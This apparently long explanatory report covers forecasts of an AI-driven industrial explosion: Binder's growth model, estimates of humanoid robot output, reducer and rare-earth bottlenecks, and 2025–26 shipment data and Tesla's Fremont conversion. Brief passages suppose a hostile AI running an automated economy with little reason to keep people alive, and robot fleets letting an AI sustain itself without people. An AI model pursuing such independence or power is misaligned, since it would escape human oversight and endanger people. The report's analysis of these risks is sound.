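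In its section on cheap power, *The AI Industrial Explosion* also considers new technology. With current technology, solar power takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, longer than any other industry Binder lists. Today's panels contain a lot of material so that they can survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder instead designs a system to last one year, since a panel in a fast-growing economy only has to work long enough to help make the next panels. His system, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Counting the factories and their construction time, it could double in about 16 days.

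This limit applies only to the energy system, and it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could hold growth back more, because they have longer supply chains and require more advanced manufacturing. In his model of present-day technology without offices and other human overheads, making energy free would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, cutting the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half.

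Some readers of the series expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. Posting as djbinder, Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for slow factories by building more of them. He is describing an economy that has already reorganised for growth, but today's chip industry might delay that reorganisation. He admits that he hasn't studied this in detail and that the tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and how fast it could expand can't be worked out from industry averages.

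Binder also assumes in his reply that AI needs about as much computing as the human brain. He accepts that growth could be much slower if AI needed 1,000 times more. In his results, robots and computing together add 0.07 years to the doubling time, and making them ten times as expensive raises this to 0.7 years. As a rough extrapolation, if computing accounts for a third of the 0.07 years, making it 1,000 times more expensive would add more than 20 years. Binder expects such inefficiency to disappear quickly because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling fast.

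### Buyers, unautomated jobs and bans

An economy that doubles every year would need buyers for an enormous amount of goods. At first, most of the buyers would be other factories, because an automated mine needs excavators and an excavator factory needs steel. But those purchases must eventually serve someone's purpose. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Reaching that level would take more than three doublings, so this demand could keep the economy growing for several years, provided that people who had lost their jobs had money to spend.

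After that, growth would depend more on competition than on what consumers wanted. A country that reinvests more can soon outproduce its rival, as in the example of the democracy and the authoritarian state, so Binder expects countries to reinvest most of their output. They might not if they trusted each other or agreed on limits.

Binder also answers the objection that some jobs may resist automation, saying that workers who lose other jobs can move into those that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could all do that task, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is an optimistic answer to the weak-links argument, because a former accountant may need years to learn specialised repair work and may live far from the broken machine. Still, if machines did 95 to 99 per cent of each job, as Lee expects for most work, then by Binder's arithmetic production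 could grow 20- to 100-fold while people remained essential.

Governments could also forbid the build-out, but Binder expects regulation to slow it, not stop it, because the robots and their profits would move to whichever state or country allowed them. Even if the United States and China agreed on a ban, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. He also discussed with Forethought why competition makes restraint unstable. His argument is stronger for the distant future than for the first years, when a few countries and companies would still control the best AI models and chips. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

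If output doubled every year, a country that started two years earlier would have four times its rival's production. It would need far fewer workers to make weapons and fewer soldiers to use them. Binder worries that rulers who no longer depended on taxes or military service could ignore their citizens, as some rulers with oil wealth already do. A hostile AI in charge of such an economy would have even less reason to keep people alive. Since the automated sector would need no human labour, it would come close to meeting Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI.

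### Whether AGI brings robots with it

For all his growth rates, Binder assumes that machines can replace any worker in industry. He expects this to follow from AGI, which he defines as AI smart enough to do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost. He thinks an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs require the same skills. For example, a mechanical engineer has to predict how objects will behave, and an animator has to reason about space and movement.

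He also argues that robot bodies are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every movement. People began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators in the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

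Remote control is the best evidence here. If a skilled person can do a job through a machine, the machine's body is good enough for that job. Operating the machine is remote work, so an AI that could do all remote work could do this job too. The split hook is less convincing evidence, because the person wearing it usually has another hand and a lifetime's experience of how objects feel.

People have mostly used remote control where nobody could safely or easily go in person, and Binder says it was worthwhile only there. One reason it wasn't worthwhile elsewhere is that the company still had to pay an operator, a cost AI would remove. But working through a machine can also be slower than working by hand, and better software might not fix this if the robot cannot feel what it is holding.

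Binder's forecast could still hold if robots were slow. A robot that works at a tenth of the assumed speed costs as much per job as one that is ten times more expensive, and in his test of higher costs the economy still doubles within about two years. So robots wouldn't need human dexterity, as long as they could somehow do every essential industrial job. The test doesn't cover jobs that robots cannot do at all, or the cost of a whole factory standing idle while a slow robot repairs one machine.

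The claim about remote work also depends on taking "every remote job" literally. Some remote jobs, such as flying a drone or operating a crane, require fast reactions. But an AI company might announce AGI once its system matched office workers at writing, programming and analysis, where a few seconds' delay does no harm. A robot hand has to correct its grip within a fraction of a second when a part starts to slip, so an AI could do most office work and still need a lot of new training before it could use a hand well. Binder cites robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes as evidence that existing training methods work for manual tasks, but those tasks are much simpler than repairing a turbine.

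In his reply about chips, Binder says he assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already complete. He does not estimate how long that research will take, and he thinks current AI systems are not close to AGI. The person who reposted Forethought's interview with him on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Lee thinks the robots that Binder's model starts with will take decades to develop, so he could accept all of Binder's growth rates and still expect people to be doing the repairs in 2050.

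## Estimates of how fast robot production could grow

Damon Binder leaves open whether suppliers could deliver enough parts for all the robots in his model. Other forecasters have estimated how many robots the world's factories could make, assuming someone has designed one that can do most manual work and buyers therefore want as many as they can get. Their estimates for the first few years after that point range from about 1.5 million to a billion robots a year.

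### Turning car factories over to robots

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year if it built them instead of cars and produced the same total mass. He said that carmakers produced more than 60 million cars a year and took in over $2 trillion, while makers of industrial robots produced hundreds of thousands of machines a year.

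Shulman points to American industry's conversion to war production in the Second World War, which took several years, and expects AI to help with a new conversion by managing every step and directing inexperienced workers. He considers hands the scarcest part of a robot. They are expensive partly because manufacturers make few of them, and manufacturers have little reason to make more until software can control them well. A robot industry ten times the size of today's car industry could make 10 billion humanoids a year, and Shulman thinks human muscle would then hardly matter.

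Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote out a similar calculation in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025):

robots per year = cars per year × mass of a car × conversion efficiency ÷ mass of a robot

If factories that make 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kg each, switched to making 80 kg robots with 50 per cent efficiency, they would produce about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks factories might reach that rate in under five years, though he says it could also take much longer.

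Todd expects demand on this scale because robots would become cheap. If costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, a thousandfold increase would cut the price from about $100,000 to $10,000. Over three years of non-stop work, $10,000 comes to roughly 40 cents an hour. Maintenance might double this, and electricity would add about 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but this would shrink within a few years. He concludes that a robot would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour.

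Todd's allowance for maintenance looks low. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, *Once robots can do physical jobs*, one reader calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times the American average, and would wear out several engines and transmissions. Todd conceded that his estimates of hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two. Robots would still be far cheaper than workers in rich countries, so there would probably still be demand for them. But factories would have to make spare parts as well as new robots.

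A bigger problem with the mass calculation is that a kilogram of robot is harder to make than a kilogram of car, because a humanoid has many more motors and joints for its weight. Todd accepted that the extra processing might halve his estimate, which would leave it in the hundreds of millions of robots a year. He also repeated a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's current lithium production. A commenter on his newsletter argued that car factories usually stop because parts fail to arrive, rather than because the factory is too small, which would make factory capacity the wrong thing to measure.

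Todd expects a far longer wait if robot makers could not use car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled annually, or 44 years if it grew by 30 per cent a year, a rate he says many large companies have sustained. Seventeen years is within Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass production.

### What the wartime factories achieved

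Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Todd with two sets of what he called "wild guesses". If humans were in charge and treated humanoids as the key to winning a war, he thought annual output might grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. If superintelligent AI were in charge, he guessed factories would reach a billion a year within about a year. The AI could study decades of data from carmakers and robot companies, spend a week planning how to refit existing factories, and have them making about a million robots a year six months later.

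Aircraft production in World War II is not a precedent for tenfold annual growth five years in a row. Kokotajlo himself recalled that production of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. According to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, a 105-fold rise, or about 2.5-fold a year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, the same growth would give about a million a year after five years and a billion a year after about 12. Todd agreed that wartime factories had not sustained tenfold growth for five years.

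Those factories also had a head start. The official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits British and French orders in 1939 and 1940 with bringing forward the peak of American aircraft production by as much as a year. The US government then paid almost 90 per cent of the cost of expanding and converting factories. Even with money available, progress stalled in the summer of 1940, while manufacturers and Congress argued over taxes and profits. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them.

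Kokotajlo's guess for superintelligent AI is harder to check, because nothing like it has happened. He argues that slow suppliers and regulators have not stopped SpaceX from moving about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and that superintelligent managers would surely outdo SpaceX. But in the race ending of *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote a few months later, robot production is only a million a month one year after superintelligence arrives, roughly an eightieth of his earlier guess.

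### Counting robots instead of kilograms

In their April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière start from the number of robots that manufacturers already make.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
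| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this projection very speculative. They trust the trend for quadruped robots more, because customers already use them for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers sell basic models for about $1,600.

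A robot that could do most manual work would cause a demand shock, a sudden and very large rise in demand. To estimate its effect, Denain and Rivière compare how fast factories increased their output of other complex goods before and after such shocks. The last column shows the growth rate after the shock divided by the rate before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
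|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

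The estimate uses speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes rubber and drones. Excluding rubber makes sense because an industry that starts from almost nothing can easily multiply its output. Excluding drones is harder to justify because they are the product on the list most similar to a robot, and their speed-up was the smallest. However, Ukraine's drone suppliers started in small workshops and grew to make more than 2 million drones a year.

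Denain and Rivière apply the speed-ups to a shock at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid output will have reached about 200,000 a year and its growth will have slowed to a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. A speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 raises annual growth to 3.5- to 5.5-fold. Over three years, output would grow 44- to 170-fold, reaching roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Replacing manual labour could be worth far more than any of these wartime products, so companies would have stronger reasons to expand, but they would lack a wartime government's power to redirect whole industries.

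### Buildings and gearboxes

Building new factories causes the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a new factory in China if funding is unlimited. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, while refitting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Ford, for example, converted its Louisville plant from petrol cars to electric ones in eight to ten months. Converting a car plant to make robots would probably take longer, because robots share fewer parts and tools with petrol cars than electric cars do.

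The factories themselves would not need many people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 workers could build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate assumes that RoboFab, a factory owned by the American company Agility, will eventually make 6,000 robots a year, 60 per cent of its target. It now makes 150 to 500 a year. If other factories used space no more efficiently than RoboFab does today, making 10 million robots a year would require at least 250 plants the size of Tesla's.

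Robot makers then need parts. For each component, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly production by the number that one robot uses.

| Component | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
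| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Lead screws, ball screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

Reducers run out first. A reducer is a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong motion of a joint. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that carries heavy loads in joints such as the thighs. A humanoid in this estimate needs six, so the ceiling is

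3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, also limit production to about 500,000 robots a year, because about 2 million are made each year and each robot uses four. That limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Cameras, bearings and batteries are much less scarce. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 per cent of the cameras that factories already make.

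The true ceiling today is lower, because the calculation assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid and that the hands are fairly simple. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think hands like these could triple the number of reducers per robot. Their basic humanoid uses 22. If it needed 66, and the extra 44 were all strain wave reducers (the small type used in wrists and fingers), today's supply would be enough for only about 210,000 robots.

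These numbers are rough. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot components, because robots have no standard parts list and supply data are poor. In *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, Emerson Alden disputes that reducers limit Western robot makers at all. He adds that many Chinese humanoids avoid expensive precision reducers by using large, powerful motors with very little gearing, but these motors need more magnet material, which is also scarce. Alden estimates that making 10 million robots a year would use about 12 per cent of the world's supply of heavy rare earths, which help magnets withstand heat, and about 10 per cent of its neodymium and praseodymium, which make magnets strong.

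Reducer makers can also expand. Reducers must be made to tolerances of micrometres, but unlike chips they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily. Existing plans suggest four times as many reducers by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise the multiple to between 10 and 30. That would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. However, McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (2026) reports that suppliers of many of the most critical parts are still at an early stage of large-scale production.

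With these limits included, Denain and Rivière expect lower output than the wartime comparisons suggest. After a shock at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by then, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well and probably robots with simple hands. Drone production would grow much faster because workshops can make drones without special factories, and they think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the same date.

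### Why the estimates differ a hundredfold

Todd's figure of a billion robots is 100 times the upper end of what Denain and Rivière call plausible. Part of the gap arises because Todd converts car production into robot production by weight. One car weighs as much as about 19 robots, and Todd lowers this to nine to allow for inefficiency. Comparing factories by floor space gives a much lower estimate. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and Denain and Rivière expect robot factories to make about 0.09 humanoids. At that rate, the space that now produces 90 million cars a year would produce about 80 million robots, or about a tenth of Todd's figure. *AI 2027* also assumes that a converted factory would make one robot for each car it would have made.

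Estimates based on total mass also miss shortages of particular materials. By Alden's figures, making a billion robots a year would take about ten times the neodymium and praseodymium, and twelve times the heavy rare earths, that the world now produces. Engineers could use weaker magnets in the larger joints, but the motors would be about 30 per cent heavier.

The difference in time frame matters at least as much. Todd allows up to five years, while Denain and Rivière allow three. If humanoid output kept growing 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year for another two years, 5 to 10 million would become roughly 60 to 300 million. Much of the apparent disagreement would disappear, provided that suppliers of reducers, magnets and everything else could keep growing that fast.

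Todd assumes that people manage the build-up, as do Denain and Rivière but not Shulman or Kokotajlo, so management does not explain the gap between Todd's figures and Denain and Rivière's. Todd guesses that superintelligent help could make the build-up 2 to 10 times as fast. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out such help, which could be a serious omission, because a much better engineer might design a robot that avoids whichever part is scarce. But even a perfect design would not remove every delay. Kokotajlo's refitted factories would make a million robots a year after six months. That is twice as many robots as the current supply of reducers allows, and six months is the shortest time Denain and Rivière give for refitting an American car plant.

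They also leave out robots that build more robots, because they expect this to matter only after the first waves of production. Their staffing estimate supports this expectation, since countries with large car industries could find the 160,000 workers needed to build and run the first 20 plants without robots. Todd makes the same point about the early years, though he adds that robots would let factories run day and night. Later, companies might struggle to hire enough people, and growth would then depend on the kind of feedback that Binder models.

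### Ten million robots as a workforce

*Global job quality stagnates despite resilient growth* (ILO, 2026), a release from the UN's labour agency, puts world unemployment at 4.9 per cent, or 186 million people, which implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion. If a full-time worker does 2,000 hours a year, a robot working every hour of the year at human speed would replace about 4.4 workers. A slower robot that also stopped for charging and repairs would replace far fewer.

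| How each robot works | Full-time workers matched by 10 million robots | Share of the world's labour force |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour of the year, at human speed | 44 million | 1.2% |
| 20 hours a day, at human speed | 37 million | 1.0% |
| 20 hours a day, at half human speed | 18 million | 0.5% |
| One 8-hour shift, 250 days a year, at half human speed | 5 million | 0.1% |

If robot output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 10 million a year over the three years to the end of 2030, factories would have made about 7.5 million robots in that time. If production then stayed at 10 million a year and each robot lasted three years, as Todd assumes, the stock would settle at 30 million. Working around the clock at human speed, those robots would do as much work as about 130 million people, or 3.5 per cent of the global labour force.

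At Todd's figure of a billion robots a year, one year's production, working non-stop at human speed, would match 4.4 billion full-time workers, more than the whole labour force. Depending on the estimate, robots could replace most manual workers within about five years or would still be a small addition to the workforce by then.

Even the smaller number could matter to an AI trying to survive without people, because 10 million robots running almost constantly could work about as many hours as the people who, by Cotra's guess, keep today's AI going. But the robots would also need the right skills and be in the right places. Denain and Rivière expect early demand to come from warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing, where robots can manage with simple hands. Robots like these would not be able to service a lithography machine or mend a power line.

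## Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026: output, abilities and company targets

The production estimates assume a robot that can do most manual work, and nobody sells one yet. But manufacturers are making humanoids faster than ever. The research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 installed worldwide in 2025, according to Gizmochina (2026). It counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of that year, according to the Chinese news report *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (IT之家, 2026).

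### Shipments by maker

Chinese companies make nearly all of these robots. The first-half figures below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Each maker's third-quarter figure is its market share, as estimated by Counterpoint, multiplied by a total of 16,000 robots.

| Maker | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
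|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 | about 4,600 | about 14,300 |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | about 4,200 | about 11,200 |
| UBTech | about 1,000 | about 3,200 | about 4,200 |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | about 800 | about 1,900 |
| All makers | over 22,000 | over 16,000 | over 38,000 |

UBTech accounts for about half of the third-quarter rise. Shipments from AgiBot, the largest maker, have stopped growing for now. They were about 4,850 robots a quarter in the first half and slightly fewer in the third quarter. Its production has also been steady. AgiBot (2026) announced its 10,000th robot at the end of March and its 15,000th at the end of June, and Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts the 20,000th in September. In July, AgiBot reportedly expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. To reach 40,000, it would have to ship about 25,700 in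 the last three months of the year, more than five times as many as in the previous three.

Other research firms get different totals. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) quotes Smart Analytics Global's count of 19,100 humanoids, while Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000. Smart Analytics Global attributes 8,400 of these to AgiBot, and IDC attributes just over 8,600. AgiBot claims 9,700, but it cites Counterpoint, so its claim does not independently confirm Counterpoint's figure. The firms may also disagree about what counts as a humanoid. AgiBot (2026) includes half-sized and wheeled robots in its humanoid range, and Counterpoint notes strong demand for small models, which could not do much of an adult's manual work.

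Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 97 per cent of shipments to Chinese makers. By that estimate, all other makers, including Tesla, Figure, Agility and 1X, shipped fewer than 600 robots in six months. Shipment counts may miss robots that a company builds for its own use, as Tesla does.

If shipments in the last quarter of 2026 only match those in the third, makers will ship about 54,000 humanoids this year. That would be 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which means shipments would be doubling about every seven months. Denain and Rivière found a six-month doubling time for earlier years and assumed it would lengthen to nine months by the end of 2027, so growth is slowing roughly as they expected.

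### What buyers do with the robots

By Counterpoint's count, more than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and data production. Another 19 per cent went to service and guidance, such as greeting visitors. Manufacturers took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots between them. IDC (2026) had earlier reported that more than 85 per cent of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

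Linda Sui of Smart Analytics Global reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent of first-half shipments, up from about 50 per cent a year before. The apparent conflict with Counterpoint's breakdown may arise because "commercial" uses can include renting out dancing robots. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for judging whether robots can replace workers.

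People steer robots for data production through tasks to record examples for AI to learn from. These robots do no paid work, and companies will keep buying them only while they expect the recordings to lead to a better robot.

Most of the growth in the third quarter came from service jobs. A new series of lifelike robots for reception desks, tours and exhibitions helped UBTech rise to third place. Counterpoint expects AgiBot to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year. Galbot's robots have moved from trials to daily operation in pharmacies that it runs with the delivery company Meituan. Working in a pharmacy is harder than performing in a show because the stock keeps changing and the robot has to work around the clock.

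### Robots on production lines

AgiBot describes several factory deployments of its G2 industrial robot. At Longcheer Technology, the G2 loads tablets into testing stations beside a conveyor and unloads them, and AgiBot said in March that it planned to add hundreds more robots. At the car-parts maker Joyson Electronics, the G2 completes an assembly job in as little as 12.97 seconds, with a success rate above 99 per cent. At Hprose's plant in Nanchang, the G2 arrived in December 2025 for stress tests and later joined the production line, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026).

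A robot that takes 12.97 seconds per cycle completes about 278 cycles an hour, so even a 1 per cent failure rate would mean nearly three failures an hour. If a worker needed a minute to deal with each failure, one person could look after about 20 robots. The factory would save a great deal of labour but would still need someone on every shift, much as Lee expects.

In late June, AgiBot (2026) livestreamed about 100 hours of the G2 working at a tablet inspection station, at the line's normal pace and next to human workers. A long livestream is more convincing than an edited video, but about four days of continuous work is too short to resolve Lee's doubts about wear and repair.

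These projects have also spread more slowly than their backers suggested. AgiBot announced in March that its robots were moving from pilots to "scaled deployment" in industry. Counterpoint predicted in August that more industrial pilots would become mass deployments in the second half of 2026. In December its analyst Ethan Qi said factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage, and he now expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027.

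### How robots learn

Many developers start with teleoperated demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot's arms from a distance while the robot records its camera images and joint positions. Engineers then train a neural network to predict what the operator did next, given the images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". The trained network, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns images and instructions directly into movements.

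A robot trained this way copes badly once it drifts into a situation that no operator demonstrated. The risk of failure also grows with the length of the job. If any mistake ruins the job and the robot gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes an *n*-step job with probability *p*^*n*. At 99 per cent per step, it completes a 50-step job only about 60 per cent of the time. The robot therefore has to learn to notice and correct its mistakes, which developers can teach by training it on recorded recoveries or letting it practise.

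Practice usually means reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries many actions and the training process strengthens those that earn a higher score. Thousands of virtual robots can do this in a simulator, where falls don't damage hardware. Engineers vary the simulated friction, weights and lighting so that the robot doesn't rely on details that differ in reality. Simulation has worked well for walking but works less well for hands, because simulators are poor at predicting how soft or slippery objects behave when gripped.

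Tesla plans to combine these methods. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a report on the company's December shareholder meeting, describes an "Optimus Academy" in which robots first learn from human data and then practise in simulation and in the real world. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* puts the academy's size at 10,000 to 20,000 robots. Tesla collects driving data from millions of customers' cars, but Musk acknowledged that it has no such fleet of robots.

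Some developers now add a world model, which predicts how a scene will change as the robot acts. Counterpoint claims that this lets robots handle new tasks after few or no demonstrations, but it gives no success rates. Galbot announced successful tests on production lines at the battery maker CATL, and Counterpoint takes this as evidence that Galbot's robots adapt quickly to new surroundings. AgiBot's figure of 99 per cent is for one job at a known workstation, so it does not show how well the G2 would do a job it had not been prepared for.

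A robot's ability to do unfamiliar jobs matters most for the forecasts in which AI maintains itself, because repairs vary so much. Musk accepts that Optimus still needs work before it can handle open-ended tasks, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026). In October he promised that a video of the robot doing things nobody had programmed in advance would come within a month or two, though a video would show only that Optimus can succeed, not how often it does.

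### Touch, data and simple grippers

Rodney Brooks, whose doubts about touch came up in Cotra's debate with Lee, argued in 2025 that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity from video, because people do much of their manual work by feel and video doesn't record touch. For example, someone with numbed fingertips can see a match clearly and still struggle to pick it up and strike it.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, noted in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have no comparable amount of data to learn from. If 10,000 robots at Tesla's academy practised for 20 hours a day, they would gather about 23 years of experience daily and take 12 years to reach 100,000 years of experience. With 20,000 robots, it would take six years. This comparison is rough because an hour of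 practice may not be worth the same as an hour of reading, and simulation could supply some of the data.

Goldberg thinks engineers can use conventional methods to make robots good enough for paid work, and that the robots can then collect data on the job. Galbot is trying something similar by using records from its shops to improve its software. If this works, simple commercial robots could lead to more capable ones, and sales to shops and factories would matter more than their current share of shipments suggests.

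Simple grippers may be enough for many jobs, because those jobs don't require much dexterity. Moving a tablet in and out of a testing station takes accuracy, but the object always has the same shape and arrives in the same place. Binder's example of people who farm and weld with split hooks also suggests that a good controller can make up for a crude hand. AgiBot's figures are consistent with this. Its spin-off AgiLink has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). AgiBot has built 20,000 robots, and those hands are enough for only about 7,500 of them, so most probably have simpler hands or grippers.

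However, robot makers are still spending heavily on better hands. Tesla's managers call the hand the hardest part of Optimus. AgiLink's newest hand can sense touch over its whole surface, which partly answers Brooks's objection. Developers would still have to record skilled work with such sensors, and recordings from one hand may be of limited use for a hand of a different shape. The evidence so far supports using simple grippers only for repetitive work on objects of known shape.

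### Forecasts that have come due

Companies have greatly overestimated how many robots they would make, but their forecasts of when production would start have been more accurate. Musk predicted that Tesla would make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026). WAM's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia places Tesla among the makers that shipped 150 to 500 robots that year. Counterpoint gives Tesla about 5 per cent of the market, or roughly 800 robots, which is still less than a fifth of Musk's forecast. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports Musk's next set of dates.

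| Forecast | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Musk: 5,000 Optimus robots made in 2025 | Between 150 and about 800 shipped, depending on the count |
| Musk, October 2025: new Optimus on show in February or March 2026 | Tesla had still not shown it in late October |
| Musk, October 2025: a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Most equipment installed by October, with full output at least a year away |
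| Tesla, January 2026: production starts before the end of 2026 | Tesla announced the start on 21 October |
| UBTech: 2,000 to 3,000 Walker S robots in 2026, later raised to 5,000 | About 4,200 UBTech humanoids of all kinds by September |
| AgiBot, reportedly in July 2026: 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026 | About 14,300 by September |
| Counterpoint, August 2026: over 50,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026 | Over 38,000 by September |

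To reach Counterpoint's forecast, makers need to ship only 12,000 more robots in the last quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third. The forecast was also the easiest to get right, because Counterpoint already had half the year's figures when making it.

### Converting Fremont

Forecasters who expect a rapid build-up often assume that carmakers can turn their factories over to robots. Tesla is now trying this at Fremont in California. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla listed capacity there for 100,000 Model S and Model X cars a year, but it was using at most half of this. According to figures in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it made about 50,500 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the year to March 2026, including the Cybertruck, which it builds in Texas. Tesla therefore gave up little by closing the Model S and Model X line, but a carmaker with a busy factory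 would lose far more.

Musk announced the closure in January 2026, and the last cars came off the line in early May, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Workers cleared the old equipment in 46 days. Tesla was installing the first robot lines in July and announced on 21 October that production had begun. About five and a half months passed between the last car and the first production-quality robots. Denain and Rivière allow six to ten months for refitting an American car plant, and Kokotajlo guessed six months even with superintelligent AI in charge. Tesla has already matched the shortest of these estimates under human management.

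Full output is much further off. cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that reaching 20,000 robots a week will probably take at least a year, perhaps somewhat longer. That would be about a million a year, the rate that Kokotajlo's refitted factories reach after six months. Fremont would take at least 17 months from the last car to reach the same rate.

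Musk blames the delay on how new the robot is. In a call with investors that AllMind transcribed, he describes Optimus as the hardest product Tesla has had to scale up, because every part is new and no supply chain existed. An electric car could use ordinary wheels, mirrors and windscreens. Tesla has to get about 10,000 components and production items working, and its engineers are still changing parts of the design. They also have to make the robot last longer, and Musk hopes they will do this by the end of 2027.

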